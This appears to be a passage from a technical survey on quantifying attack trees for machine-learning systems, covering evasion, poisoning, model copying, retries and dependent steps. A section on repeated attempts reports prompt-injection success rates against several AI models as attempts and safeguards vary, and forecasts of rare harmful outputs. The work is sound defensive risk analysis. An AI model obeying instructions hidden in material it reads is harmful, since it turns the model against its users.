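Even with a fixed success criterion, the analyst can count across different things. Suppose an attacker puts a patterned sticker on a stop sign at a junction. The leaf is "the car misreads the altered sign", and its value is 0.3. This could mean any of the following:

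| What the number measures | What it means for the altered sign |
|---|---|
| Share of vulnerable inputs | The sticker works every time on 30% of the city's stop signs and never on the rest. This sign may be in either group. |
| Chance per try on one input | Each car that passes this sign has a 30% chance of misreading it, depending on light, speed and angle. |
| Chance over training runs | If the manufacturer trained the classifier many times from different random starting points, 30% of the resulting classifiers would misread this sign. |
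| The analyst's degree of belief | Nobody has tested the sign, and the analyst considers 3 to 7 fair odds that cars will misread it. |
| How often attackers choose the method | Of the attackers who target road signs, 30% use stickers. |

These meanings lead to different predictions. Suppose 1,000 cars with the same classifier pass the sign. If 0.3 is the chance per try, about 300 of them misread it, and an attacker who needs only one error can wait for it. If 0.3 is the chance over training runs, and the conditions are the same for every car, there is a 30% chance that all 1,000 misread the sign and a 70% chance that none do. The expected number of errors is 300 either way, but the manufacturer risks the whole fleet failing at once only in the second case.

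If 0.3 is the share of signs that are vulnerable, it is the right value only for an attacker who targets one particular junction, because an attacker who would accept any junction can test signs beforehand and pick one that works.

A degree of belief differs from the others because a single test drive could move it close to 0 or 1 even if the sign has not changed. Analysts often start from verbal ratings. *strideSEA* (2025), a security evaluation method built around the STRIDE checklist, converts low, moderate and high likelihood to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, then uses these numbers as if they were measured frequencies. An attack that needs two "moderate" steps gets a probability of 0.25, which looks like a measurement but contains no more information than the two ratings.

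How often attackers choose a method does not affect whether it works. Stickers could fool every car even if attackers rarely used them. Schneier already listed the probability that an attack succeeds separately from the likelihood that an attacker will try it.

Yamaguchi (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, combines several of these meanings in one number. For each method of altering an image, Yamaguchi multiplies the classifier's error rate in an experiment by a value between 0 and 1 for how easily attackers can use the method. A method with ready-made code in a public library scores higher than one that exists only as a research prototype. Yamaguchi then multiplies the result by the probabilities of conventional steps, such as getting access to the classifier, and suggests taking these probabilities from sources like crime reports. Closer to the root, the calculation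 sums the branches, weighted by how often attackers choose each one.

The result may roughly forecast how often successful attacks will occur, but it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. An error rate of 0.6 multiplied by an ease of use of 0.5 gives 0.3, and so does an error rate of 0.3 multiplied by an ease of use of 1. If someone publishes code that raises the first method's ease of use to 1, its value doubles, although the classifier is no weaker. The weights can also hide a dangerous branch. Suppose one branch has a probability of 0.9 and a weight of 0.2, and another has a probability of 0.1 and a weight of 0.8. The weighted sum is 0.26, but an attacker who takes the first branch succeeds 90% of the time.

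These special features of evasion attacks need separate treatment. Yamaguchi argues that conventional attack trees cannot represent them, but a conventional tree can do so by recording the error rate, ease of use and frequency as three attributes.

The easiest way for an analyst to avoid the ambiguity is to first write down the question the number should answer. Kordy and colleagues show that "What are the costs of the attacker?" is incomplete, because it could refer to minimum, maximum or average costs. They recommend stating the quantity, whose quantity it is, whether one wants its minimum or some other summary, and how the steps are carried out (for instance, one after another). For a learned model, the question also needs a success criterion and a type of event. A complete question might be "What is the probability that a car of this make, passing this sign in daylight, misreads it for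 at least one second?"

### Thresholds

To see how much the choice of threshold matters, suppose poisoning lowers a model's accuracy by 4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points across training runs, and that the drop $D$ follows a normal distribution. The probability that the drop is at least $t$ points is

$$P(D \ge t) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-4}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The value of the leaf then depends heavily on $t$:

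| Success criterion | Value of the leaf |
|---|---:|
| Accuracy falls by at least 2 points | 0.84 |
| At least 3 points | 0.69 |
| At least 4 points | 0.50 |
| At least 5 points | 0.31 |
| At least 6 points | 0.16 |

The attack is the same in every row. Two analysts could agree on all the experimental results, yet one could enter 0.31 in their tree and the other 0.69. Neither would be wrong, but anyone who compared the trees without checking the thresholds would conclude that one system was more than twice as vulnerable as the other.

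The threshold also affects how useful a defence appears. Suppose that filtering the training data reduces the average drop from 4 points to 3 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The probability at the leaf for "at least 5 points" then falls by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16, while the probability at the leaf for "at least 3 points" falls by just over a quarter, from 0.69 to 0.50.

The best reason for choosing a particular threshold is that crossing it has a consequence. If a contract requires a spam filter to be 95% accurate and its normal accuracy is 98%, a drop of more than 3 points has legal consequences. Without such a boundary, the threshold is largely arbitrary. With a threshold of 5 points, for example, drops of 5.1 and 15 points count equally as successes, and drops of 4.9 points and zero count equally as failures. Kordy and colleagues note that if one player succeeds with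 probability $p$, the other succeeds with probability $1-p$. The defender would then count as successful in 69% of training runs, including many in which the model has become noticeably worse.

Thresholds cause a different problem when one step feeds into another. Suppose an attacker copies a model and uses the copy to prepare a second attack. The copy agrees with the target on either 70% or 95% of inputs, and the two results are equally likely. The second attack works with probability 0.2 from the poorer copy and 0.8 from the better one. The attacker's overall chance is

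$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.50$$

Suppose the tree has an AND node whose children are "obtain a copy with at least 90% agreement" and "carry out the second attack from such a copy". Their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, so the AND node gets $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$. This is 0.10 too low because it leaves out the chance that the attacker ends up with the poorer copy and succeeds anyway.

The loss can be much greater when quality varies continuously. If agreement is equally likely to be anywhere between 70% and 95%, and the chance of success rises linearly from 0.2 to 0.8 over that range, the true probability is still 0.50. But only a fifth of the copies reach 90%, and the second attack succeeds from those copies with an average probability of 0.74, so the tree gives $0.2 \times 0.74 = 0.15$.

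Lowering the threshold to 70% corrects the total in the two-copy example. Every copy then counts as a success, so the first leaf is always 1, the second leaf is the average of 0.2 and 0.8, and the product is 0.50. However, the first leaf can no longer reflect a defence that makes good copies rarer. If only one copy in five is good, the true probability falls to $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, but the tree with the 70% threshold still gives 0.50 until someone measures the second leaf again. The tree with the 90% threshold gives 0.16, which overstates the defence's benefit.

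An analyst can also make the estimate worse by taking the two leaves' probabilities from unrelated experiments. If the first leaf is the 0.5 chance of a good copy, and the second is the 0.5 average success rate over all copies, the product is 0.25, half the true value. The second leaf has to be the chance of success given that the first step met its criterion, as the 0.7 for preparing a malicious file was in the previous section's worked example.

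### Bands, distributions and fuzzy values

The most direct way to keep more information is to divide the outcome into several bands and give each its own leaves. In the two-copy example, one branch would represent a good copy followed by a successful attack, with probability 0.40, and another a poor copy followed by a successful attack, with probability 0.10. The total should be 0.50, but the usual OR rule assumes that the branches are independent and gives $1 - 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.46$. A program that looks for the single most likely attack gives 0.40, as if the attacker could choose the copy's quality.

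Because a copy cannot be both good and poor, the analyst has to add the two probabilities. The tree therefore needs a special OR node, or some other way to record that the branches exclude each other. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that lets analysts state relations between steps that the tree's structure does not contain, and assign values to inner nodes as well as leaves. The method was developed for cases where reliable leaf values are hard to get, but it could also be used for bands. The main drawback of using bands is the number of branches. A tree that spells out three bands at each of four successive steps has $3^4 = 81$ combinations, and the analyst needs data for each band.

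A leaf can instead carry the whole distribution of outcomes. If $q$ is the quality of the copy, $p(q)$ its probability density and $s(q)$ the chance that the second attack works from a copy of that quality, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \int s(q)\,p(q)\,dq$$

This needs no threshold until the analyst reaches a node that really is true or false. A computer can estimate the integral by drawing many random copies from the distribution and checking how often the second attack succeeds. Measuring $s(q)$ is difficult because researchers would have to make copies of many qualities and run the second attack from each, whereas published experiments may report only one success rate for the copies their method produced. The analyst also has to define how each AND and OR node combines distributions.

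There is some precedent for such leaves. In *QuADTool*, Dorfhuber, Eisentraut and colleagues (2024) define the values on a tree generally enough to include probability distributions, and mention distributions that describe how the chance of success grows over time. Their program also lets the user enter an estimate with an error bound and a confidence level, for example "0.31, within 0.05, with 95% confidence", and works out bounds for the root. These bounds account for sampling error in estimates like the 0.31, but they don't measure how far accuracy falls when the attack misses its threshold.

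*Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) uses fuzzy numbers for the values attached to the leaves of an attack tree. Despite the name, an attack cannot partly succeed, because every node still either succeeds or fails. A fuzzy number assigns each possible value a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. An analyst who thinks that a step's probability of success is about 0.3, and certainly between 0.2 and 0.5, could use a triangle that rises from 0 at 0.2 to a peak of 1 at 0.3 and falls back to 0 at 0.5. If a second step has a known probability of 0.7, the probability that both succeed is a triangle from 0.14 to 0.35 with its peak at 0.21.

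Dang and colleagues combine fuzzy numbers using a rule from Lotfi Zadeh, who introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. The confidence in a combination of values is the lowest confidence among those values. If several combinations lead to the same result, it gets the highest of their confidences. The order of the calculation can change the result. In one example, a bank robber can enter by a route that takes no time or by one that takes 5 minutes, and then needs either 50 or 60 minutes to open the vault. The fastest attack uses the first route, so it takes 50 or 60 minutes. But someone who first computes a fuzzy total for each route, and then takes the minimum of the two totals, gets 55 minutes as a third possibility, which would require the same vault to take 60 minutes on the first route and 50 on the second.

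Dang and colleagues prove that an upward pass avoids this error if no step appears twice, and the pass takes time proportional to the size of the tree. If the tree has shared steps, the pass can give wrong answers. The decision diagrams from the previous section do not help with shared steps, because fuzzy values do not satisfy the distributive law. Dang and colleagues leave this case to future work. The shapes also complicate the calculation in practice, because the minimum of two triangles need not be a triangle.

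Analysts can assign fuzzy values without data, but the values are hard to check later. Enough trials can refute a claim that an attack works 30% of the time, but it is much less clear which test results would contradict a triangular fuzzy value.

### Cost-damage analysis

The remaining approach keeps every node true or false and gives credit for the nodes that the attacker reaches on the way. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, assign a cost to each leaf and an amount of damage to any node, including nodes far below the root. An attack $A$ then does the total damage

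$$\text{damage}(A) = \sum_v f(v,A)\,d(v)$$

where $d(v)$ is the damage at node $v$ and $f(v,A)$ is 1 if the attack achieves that node. Their main example is a factory, with damage in thousands of dollars:

- Stop production (OR, damage 200)
  - Carry out a cyberattack (cost 1)
  - Destroy the production robot (AND, damage 100)
    - Force a door (cost 2, damage 10)
    - Place a bomb (cost 3)

An attacker who only forces the door fails by the usual standard but still does 10 in damage. The cyberattack costs 1 and does 200 in damage by stopping production. Forcing the door and placing the bomb costs 5 and does $10 + 100 + 200 = 310$ in damage, because the factory also loses its robot. In an ordinary tree, the cyberattack and the bomb would count as equally successful. When cost and damage are compared, the Pareto front consists of doing nothing, the cyberattack alone, the cyberattack with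 a forced door, and forcing the door and placing the bomb.

They also cover leaves that may fail, and replace damage with expected damage. If the door gives way with probability 0.9 and the bomb works with probability 0.4, the attacker destroys the robot with probability 0.36. The expected damage of the bomb plan is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.36 \times 100 + 0.36 \times 200 = 117$. The paper gives 112 because it assigns the damage of 10 to the case where only the bomb works, instead of the case where only the door gives way.

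This method can represent graded outcomes if the analyst adds a node for each level that matters. Take the poisoning attack again, and suppose the owner loses 20,000 dollars when accuracy falls by 3 points and another 50,000 when the fall reaches 5 points. A suitable tree is:

- Accuracy falls by at least 5 points (AND, damage 50,000)
  - Accuracy falls by at least 3 points (probability 0.69, damage 20,000)
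  - The fall reaches 5 points, given that it has reached 3 (probability 0.45)

The expected damage is $0.69 \times 20{,}000 + 0.31 \times 50{,}000 = 29{,}300$. A single node with a threshold of 5 points and a damage of 70,000 would give 21,700, because it ignores the 38% of training runs in which accuracy falls by between 3 and 5 points. The second leaf is slightly artificial because it describes how the training run turns out, not an action that the attacker performs or pays for.

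Counting partial success can change which attacks look important. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga applied their method to a published tree for a data server behind a firewall and found five attacks on the Pareto front, apart from doing nothing. A search for minimal attacks that reach the root would have found only one of them. In another published tree, the root goal was to learn the location of a giant panda in a Chinese reserve from a network of wireless sensors. Reaching that goal did much less damage than reaching some of the intermediate goals, such as taking over the base station, which would reveal the location of every panda.

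The analyst has to assign a monetary value to every kind of damage, and these values can be as speculative as any probability. For the panda reserve, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga estimated the damage from the animals' economic value. They obtained success probabilities by converting an earlier paper's five-point scores for detection into values from 0.1 to 0.9, so these probabilities are closer to degrees of belief than to frequencies. Their probabilistic model also assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker pays for all of them in advance and never tries a step twice.

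Computation is a smaller obstacle in practice than in theory. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga proved that deciding whether an attack within a given budget can do a given amount of damage is NP-complete, even in a tree without shared steps. Still, their upward pass found the Pareto front for the panda tree, which has 22 leaves, in 0.044 seconds, while checking every attack took 34 hours. For trees with shared steps, they have an efficient method only if every step is certain to work. Trees with both shared steps and uncertain success remain an open problem, and they arise when an attacker uses a single copied model for several purposes.

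## Repeated attempts and dependent steps

Most of the calculations so far are for an attacker who gets one try at each step, with the steps independent of each other. In practice, someone with an account on a live service can often try hundreds of times, and several steps may fail for the same reason. The two problems are closely related because repeated tries at one target are themselves dependent steps.

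### Success within k tries

If one try succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If $k$ tries are independent, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$P(\text{success within } k \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, no matter how many have already failed. It also assumes that the attacker needs only one success and that the defender does not respond to failed attempts.

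Failures often carry information about the target, which breaks the first assumption. Suppose researchers try an attack once on each of many inputs and it works on 30% of them. At least three situations fit this result, and they diverge as soon as the attacker tries again on the same input:

| How the inputs differ | 1 try | 2 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% always yield and the rest never do | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
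| Half yield with probability 0.6 per try and half never do | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Every input yields with probability 0.3 per try | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Only the last row follows the formula. Testing each input once would give the same success rate in every row. Retrying the inputs where the first try failed would show the difference, succeeding on none of them in the first row, about 17% in the second and 30% in the third.

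In general, let $V$ be the chance per try on a randomly chosen input, so that $p$ is the average of $V$. The chance of success within $k$ tries is then

$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-V)^k\big] \le 1-(1-p)^k$$

The inequality holds because $(1-v)^k$ is a convex function of $v$, so its average is at least its value at the average. The simple formula therefore gives an upper limit on the probability of success if the inputs differ and nothing else changes between tries. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed that limit. For example, if the chance of success rises from 0.3 on the first try to 0.5 on the second, the attacker succeeds within two tries with probability $1 - 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$, compared with 0.51 under the simple formula.

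The table describes an attacker who needs one particular input to work. An attacker who can switch to a new, randomly chosen input after each failure has a 0.97 probability of succeeding within ten tries in all three situations.

Whether resending the same input counts as a new attempt also depends on the target. An ordinary image classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, so the attacker has to change the image before trying again. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that has failed several times may still succeed.

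### Measured success as attempts increase

Some of the best public data on repeated attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page, so that the system follows them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan for one of Anthropic's models. The last column applies the simple formula to the one-attempt rate:

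| Attempts | Measured success | Independent tries |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The formula is roughly right for ten attempts and badly wrong for a hundred. A model with two groups of test cases, like the middle row of the previous table, fits much better. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.075 on 63% of the test cases and never succeeds on the rest, the predicted success rates are 4.7% after one attempt, 34.0% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Three measurements cannot establish that this explanation is right, and attacks on the remaining cases might succeed after several thousand attempts.

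VentureBeat reports figures from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the developer's own account of the model's tests. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt to inject instructions succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight. Safeguards reduced the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. A leaf labelled "inject instructions into the model" would therefore need a different value for each setting and number of attempts.

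Some test results include only the success rate after several attempts. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. An analyst who needs the one-attempt rate can only bound it. If attacks succeed on the same cases every time, the one-attempt rate for Opus 5 is also 2.0%. If all cases are equally vulnerable and the attempts are independent, it is $1 - 0.98^{1/15}$, or about 0.13%. These rates differ by a factor of about 15, and the two assumptions imply very different results for an attacker who makes a thousand attempts.

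### Forecasting beyond the tested number

A developer may test a few thousand queries before releasing a model that will answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to close this gap by measuring how likely each query is to produce a harmful response, even if no response in the test was harmful. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. If query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$ and each query runs once, the chance of at least one harmful response is

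$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each try. Very small probabilities add up over many tries. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.0003 probability of producing a harmful response, the probability of at least one harmful response is 0.95, even though no single query would look dangerous in an ordinary test.

The most important queries are the rare ones with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a small test may contain none of them. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in the test. They assume that the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries increases tenfold. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a probability of $10^{-4}$ and the worst in a thousand has $10^{-3}$. The negative logarithm (base 10) has fallen from 4 to 3,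 a factor of 0.75. It would then fall to 2.25 for 10,000 queries and about 1.69 for 100,000, so the worst query in 100,000 should succeed about 2% of the time. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test, which makes the forecast sensitive to which queries the test included.

They tested the method on queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries per substance. Across all test sizes, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard bell curve to all the queries instead of extrapolating from the most dangerous ones. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating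 and checking many responses. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 queries, they sampled repeated responses and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would succeed on more than half its tries.

A forecast that may be off by up to a factor of ten can still distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but it is less useful for a leaf whose value might be 0.05 or 0.5. Jones and colleagues also assume that the queries in the test and in later use come from the same distribution, and note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. Their forecasts suit many people trying similar things better than one person who learns from each failure.

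*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts a related quantity, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries has an elicitation probability above a threshold $\tau$. If a random query stays at or below the threshold with probability $F(\tau)$, this chance is $1-F(\tau)^n$. For example, if one query in a thousand exceeds the threshold, a thousand new queries include at least one such query with probability 0.63. The test used 7,725 queries, consisting of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and kept 70% of them for checking the forecasts. The formula treats queries as independent draws, but paraphrases of the same request are likely to succeed or fail together.

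### Attack trees that allow retries

Lenin (2015), in *Reliable and Efficient Determination of the Likelihood of Rational Attacks*, traces how attack-tree models came to allow retries. In the fully adaptive model, which Ahto Buldas and Roman Stepanenko published in 2012, the attacker chooses each step after seeing the results of the previous ones. The attacker can try each step only once, and the attack ends if the attacker is caught. A second model from the same paper lets the attacker repeat failed steps. Suppose a try succeeds with probability $p$, leads to capture with probability $d$, and otherwise fails unnoticed. An attacker who continues until success or capture succeeds with probability

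$$p + (1-p-d)\,p + (1-p-d)^2\,p + \dots = \frac{p}{p+d}$$

Only the ratio of $p$ to $d$ matters. With $p = 0.03$ and $d = 0.01$, the attacker succeeds three times out of four, and the same is true if both numbers are a hundred times smaller. A classifier that stops 99.99% of malicious files could therefore be an easy target if its owner hardly ever noticed the failed attempts.

Buldas and Lenin removed the remaining restriction in 2013. In their model the attacker pays a penalty when caught and then carries on. Every step with a probability above zero eventually succeeds, so the attacker's only concern is cost. If a try has expected expenses $E$, including penalties, the attacker makes the $n$th try only if the previous $n-1$ have failed, and the expected total is

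$$E + (1-p)E + (1-p)^2E + \dots = \frac{E}{p}$$

The analyst can now replace each leaf's cost and probability with $E/p$ and look for the cheapest attack. The ordinary upward pass for minimum cost finds it if the tree has no shared steps; otherwise the problem is again NP-complete. The attacker goes ahead if success is worth more than that attack costs. Researchers call this model failure-free because it turns every probability into 1.

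In the earlier example of the malicious file, querying the live model costs 800 and works with probability 0.3, so its expected cost with retries is $800/0.3 \approx 2{,}667$, the same value that success needed to have for a single try to break even. Retries do not change whether a one-step attack is worth starting, because each try has the same cost and chance of success, but they do help when an attack has several steps. Copying the model and preparing the file offline costs $2{,}000/0.6 + 500/0.7 \approx 4{,}048$ with retries, whereas an attacker who paid for both steps in advance and had one try needed success to be worth about 5,950. Most of the saving comes from reusing a good copy of the model when the file prepared on it fails.

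In a worked example from the 2013 paper, a software company wants to know whether a competitor would steal its code and use it in a product, which would be worth 1,101,000 to the competitor. Using the code costs about 2,111,111, so the attack is unprofitable. Stealing the code, however, costs only 0.2. The cheapest route needs an exploitable bug in the company's computer system, and the tree gives "there is a bug" a probability of 0.006 and no cost. The model divides 0 by 0.006, which makes the bug free to the attacker. This is wrong because the attacker cannot keep trying until a bug exists. In 99.4% of cases there is none, and the cheapest remaining route is a robbery that costs about 293,000.

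The mistake does not change the conclusion here, because using the code is too expensive either way. Lenin defends such models on the grounds that they are meant to overestimate the attacker. A builder needs to know a load that a beam will certainly bear, not the exact load at which it will break. Similarly, if an attack is unprofitable for someone with unlimited time and money, it should be unprofitable for everyone else. However, the owner may spend too much on security, and a high estimate cannot show that the system is vulnerable.

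A limited budget would be more realistic. An attacker with 2,400 can query the live model three times at 800 each and succeeds with probability $1-0.7^3 = 0.66$. But Lenin and Buldas found in 2014 that under a budget, even trees with one or two leaves are complicated to analyze, because the best next step can change as the attacker spends money. They doubted that the extra precision justified the effort, since it requires a very precise estimate of what success is worth to the attacker.

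Some attacks on machine learning fit these models much better than others:

| Attack | Does a retry give a new chance? | Does the attacker see failures? | What limits retries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a file and submit it to a live classifier | Yes, if the file changes each time | Yes, from the returned label | Query fees, query limits and detection |
| Put a sticker on a road sign | Perhaps, as light and angle change | Only by watching the cars | Removal of the sticker |
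| Hide instructions on a web page for AI agents | Often, with each visit | Usually only successes show | Discovery of the page |
| Poison training data | Only at the next training run | Seldom | Months between runs |
| Copy a model through queries | No, each query improves the same copy | Partly, by comparing answers | Query fees, query limits and detection |

The live classifier is the closest match to a failure-free leaf, because each try takes little effort and the result is immediate. But some files may have no working version, and each query may raise the risk of detection. An analyst can handle the first problem by splitting the leaf into one for whether a working version exists, which cannot be retried, and one for finding it, which can.

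### How far dependence can change a result

The same question arises with different steps, since success at one may make success at another more or less likely. Suppose two steps each succeed with probability 0.5. The chance that both succeed, or that at least one does, depends on how they are related:

| Relation between the steps | Both succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---:|---:|
| They always succeed or fail together | 0.50 | 0.50 |
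| They are independent | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One succeeds exactly when the other fails | 0 | 1 |

All values in between are possible too. For steps with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the limits are

$$\max(0,\,p_1+p_2-1) \le p_{\text{AND}} \le \min(p_1,p_2)$$

$$\max(p_1,p_2) \le p_{\text{OR}} \le \min(1,\,p_1+p_2)$$

An analyst who doesn't know how the steps depend on each other can apply these limits from the leaves upward and report a range at the root. Jakšić and colleagues give each AND node the lowest rating among its children. This is the upper limit, so it is exact when the steps succeed or fail together.

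In the example of the malicious file, the offline path succeeds with probability 0.42 and the live queries with probability 0.3. If the attacker tries both, the chance that at least one works is between 0.42 and 0.72. The earlier figure of 0.594 is correct only if the two paths are independent. On both paths, the attacker tries to disguise the same file from the same classifier, so if the file is hard to disguise, both will probably fail. If the analyst is confident that success on one path doesn't make success on the other less likely, the range narrows to between 0.42 and 0.594. At the bottom of that range, an attacker who adds the live queries to the offline path spends another 800 without increasing the chance of success.

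These limits are safe but often wide. If an attack requires five steps that each succeed with probability 0.7, the probability that all five succeed can be anywhere from 0 to 0.7, a range of little use to the system's owner. To narrow it, the analyst has to explain why the steps are related.

### Transferability as a common cause

Transferability is one important reason that steps in an attack on a machine learning system can be dependent. An input that fools one model often fools others, which attackers rely on when they prepare an attack on a surrogate model. Two models protecting the same system may therefore fail together.

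Suppose an email has to pass two filters from different companies. Both companies trained their filters on similar data, and 30% of the attacker's altered emails exploit a weakness that the two filters share. Each of these gets past either filter with probability 0.9. The other 70% get past either filter with probability only 0.1. Within each group, the filters' mistakes are independent. Each filter alone then lets through

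$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

and the chance of getting past both is

$$0.3 \times 0.9^2 + 0.7 \times 0.1^2 = 0.25$$

An analyst who multiplied the two overall rates would get $0.34^2 \approx 0.12$ and credit the second filter with more than twice the protection it provides.

The same dependence works against an attacker who needs to fool only one of the two models. If the filters protect different mailboxes and the attacker needs to reach only one, the attack succeeds with probability $0.34 + 0.34 - 0.25 = 0.43$, rather than the 0.56 expected if the filters failed independently. Transferability therefore raises the success probability of an AND node over similar models and lowers that of an OR node.

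The strength of the effect depends on the pair of models. The altered images of Zhang and colleagues often fooled leading commercial models, whereas the road-sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tested seldom worked on commercial cars. A transfer rate measured on one pair is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. The useful measurement for a tree is the share of inputs fooling the first model that also fool the second. In the example, that share is $0.25/0.34$, or about 74%.

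The outcomes of repeated attempts on one input also share a common cause, which is how vulnerable that input is. This is why the success rate levels off at 0.50 when attacks never succeed on half the inputs.

### Adding a Bayesian network

*A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions*, by Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer, records such relations in a Bayesian network attached to the tree. In this second diagram, an arrow from one step to another means that the second step's chance of success depends on the result of the first. Each step has a table of its probabilities of success and failure for every combination of results at the steps that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of a complete combination of successes and failures. Adding these probabilities for all the combinations in which the attacker reaches the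 root gives the overall chance of success.

Their example is an attack-defense tree about infecting a computer with a virus. The attacker sends the virus by email or on a USB stick, and the virus must then run. Anti-virus software stops the virus if the software is installed and running, unless the attacker has replaced the software with a fake. The owner installs the software with probability 0.6. It runs with probability 0.9 if installed and cannot run otherwise, so its overall chance of running is 0.54. The attacker's steps also depend on each other. For example, the attacker sends the email with probability 0.9 if they use the fake and 0.5 if they don't.

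The six basic steps give 64 combinations. Adding up the probabilities of the successful ones gives a probability of infection of 0.292. An analyst who ignored the network and treated the steps as independent, each with its overall probability, would get 0.303. The results are close only because two errors nearly cancel. The independent calculation multiplies 0.6 by 0.54 and so counts the chance of installation twice, which makes the anti-virus software look weaker than it is. It also underestimates the chance that the virus both arrives and runs, at 0.39 instead of 0.47.

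The errors no longer cancel if the owner considers a change. If the software is always installed, the true probability of infection falls from 0.292 to 0.172. The independent calculation leaves the chance of running at 0.54, so it gives a fall from 0.303 to 0.244, about half the true reduction. A root value that looks right is therefore not enough to justify assuming independence.

*Probabilistic reasoning with graphical security models* (Kordy, 2016) keeps the tree, which models security, separate from the network, which models dependence. This separation suits transferability because the analyst can account for it without changing the tree. In the two-filter example, the analyst adds an arrow in the network from "get past filter A" to "get past filter B". The probability of getting past B is then 0.74 if the email got past A and 0.14 if it did not.

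The main difficulty is filling in the tables. A step that depends on five others needs 32 probabilities, and experiments on machine learning models seldom report even one. Kordy and colleagues chose the numbers in their example by intuition and left estimating them to other research. The calculation also grows quickly, because each added step doubles the number of combinations. Kordy and colleagues reduce the work by splitting the calculation into small parts that each involve only a few steps.

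### Attacker skill and investment

The attacker's skill is another common cause. Suppose half of all attackers are experts, who succeed at each of two steps with probability 0.9, and half are novices, who succeed with probability 0.1. Each step has an overall probability of 0.5, but the chance of completing both is $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.41$, compared with 0.25 if the steps were independent. If either step is enough, the chance is 0.59, compared with 0.75 under independence. Calculating the tree once for experts and once for novices is simpler than using a network here. The separate results for completing both steps, 0.81 and 0.01, are also more informative than the average of 0.41, which describes neither group.

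Success may depend on effort as well. Pieters and Davarynejad (2015), in *Calculating Adversarial Risk from Attack Trees*, object that in existing methods, spending more on a step does not make it more likely to succeed. They replace the fixed cost and probability at each leaf with a function $f(i)$, the chance of success for an attacker who invests $i$. The function can differ between attackers with different skills. At an AND node with two children, an attacker with budget $j$ divides it to achieve

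$$f(j) = \max_{i_1+i_2 \le j} f_1(i_1)\,f_2(i_2)$$

At an OR node, the attacker instead maximises the chance that at least one step works, $1-\big(1-f_1(i_1)\big)\big(1-f_2(i_2)\big)$. Both rules treat the steps as independent once the investments are fixed.

Suppose each of two steps succeeds with probability 0.2 for an investment of 1,000, 0.6 for 2,000 and 0.7 for 3,000, and never succeeds without investment. An attacker who needs only one of the steps to succeed and has 3,000 should spend it all on one step, which gives a 0.7 chance of success. Splitting it into 2,000 and 1,000 gives 0.68. With 4,000, the best plan is to spend 2,000 on each step, which gives 0.84. The attacker's best plan can therefore change with the budget even though the system stays the same.

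Pieters and Davarynejad extend this to attackers who save up resources and attack when their average gain per unit of time is highest. The method requires that an attack with no investment has no chance of success. Otherwise the attacker's best plan would be an endless series of tiny attacks at almost no cost. This condition is easy to accept in their example, stealing a laptop. But a query to a public classifier costs a fraction of a cent and may have a small chance of success. The analyst therefore has to set a realistic minimum price for each try, such as the query fee plus a share of the cost of opening a new account after a ban.

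## Evasion attacks and trees built on measured error rates

Yamaguchi and Toshiaki Aoki built an attack tree for evasion by training three image classifiers, attacking them with 13 methods and putting the resulting error rates on the leaves. Their December 2023 paper appears to contain the only published evasion tree whose values come partly from experiments. The other values are the analysts' estimates, which have a large effect on the final number.

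### Machine learning steps and conventional steps

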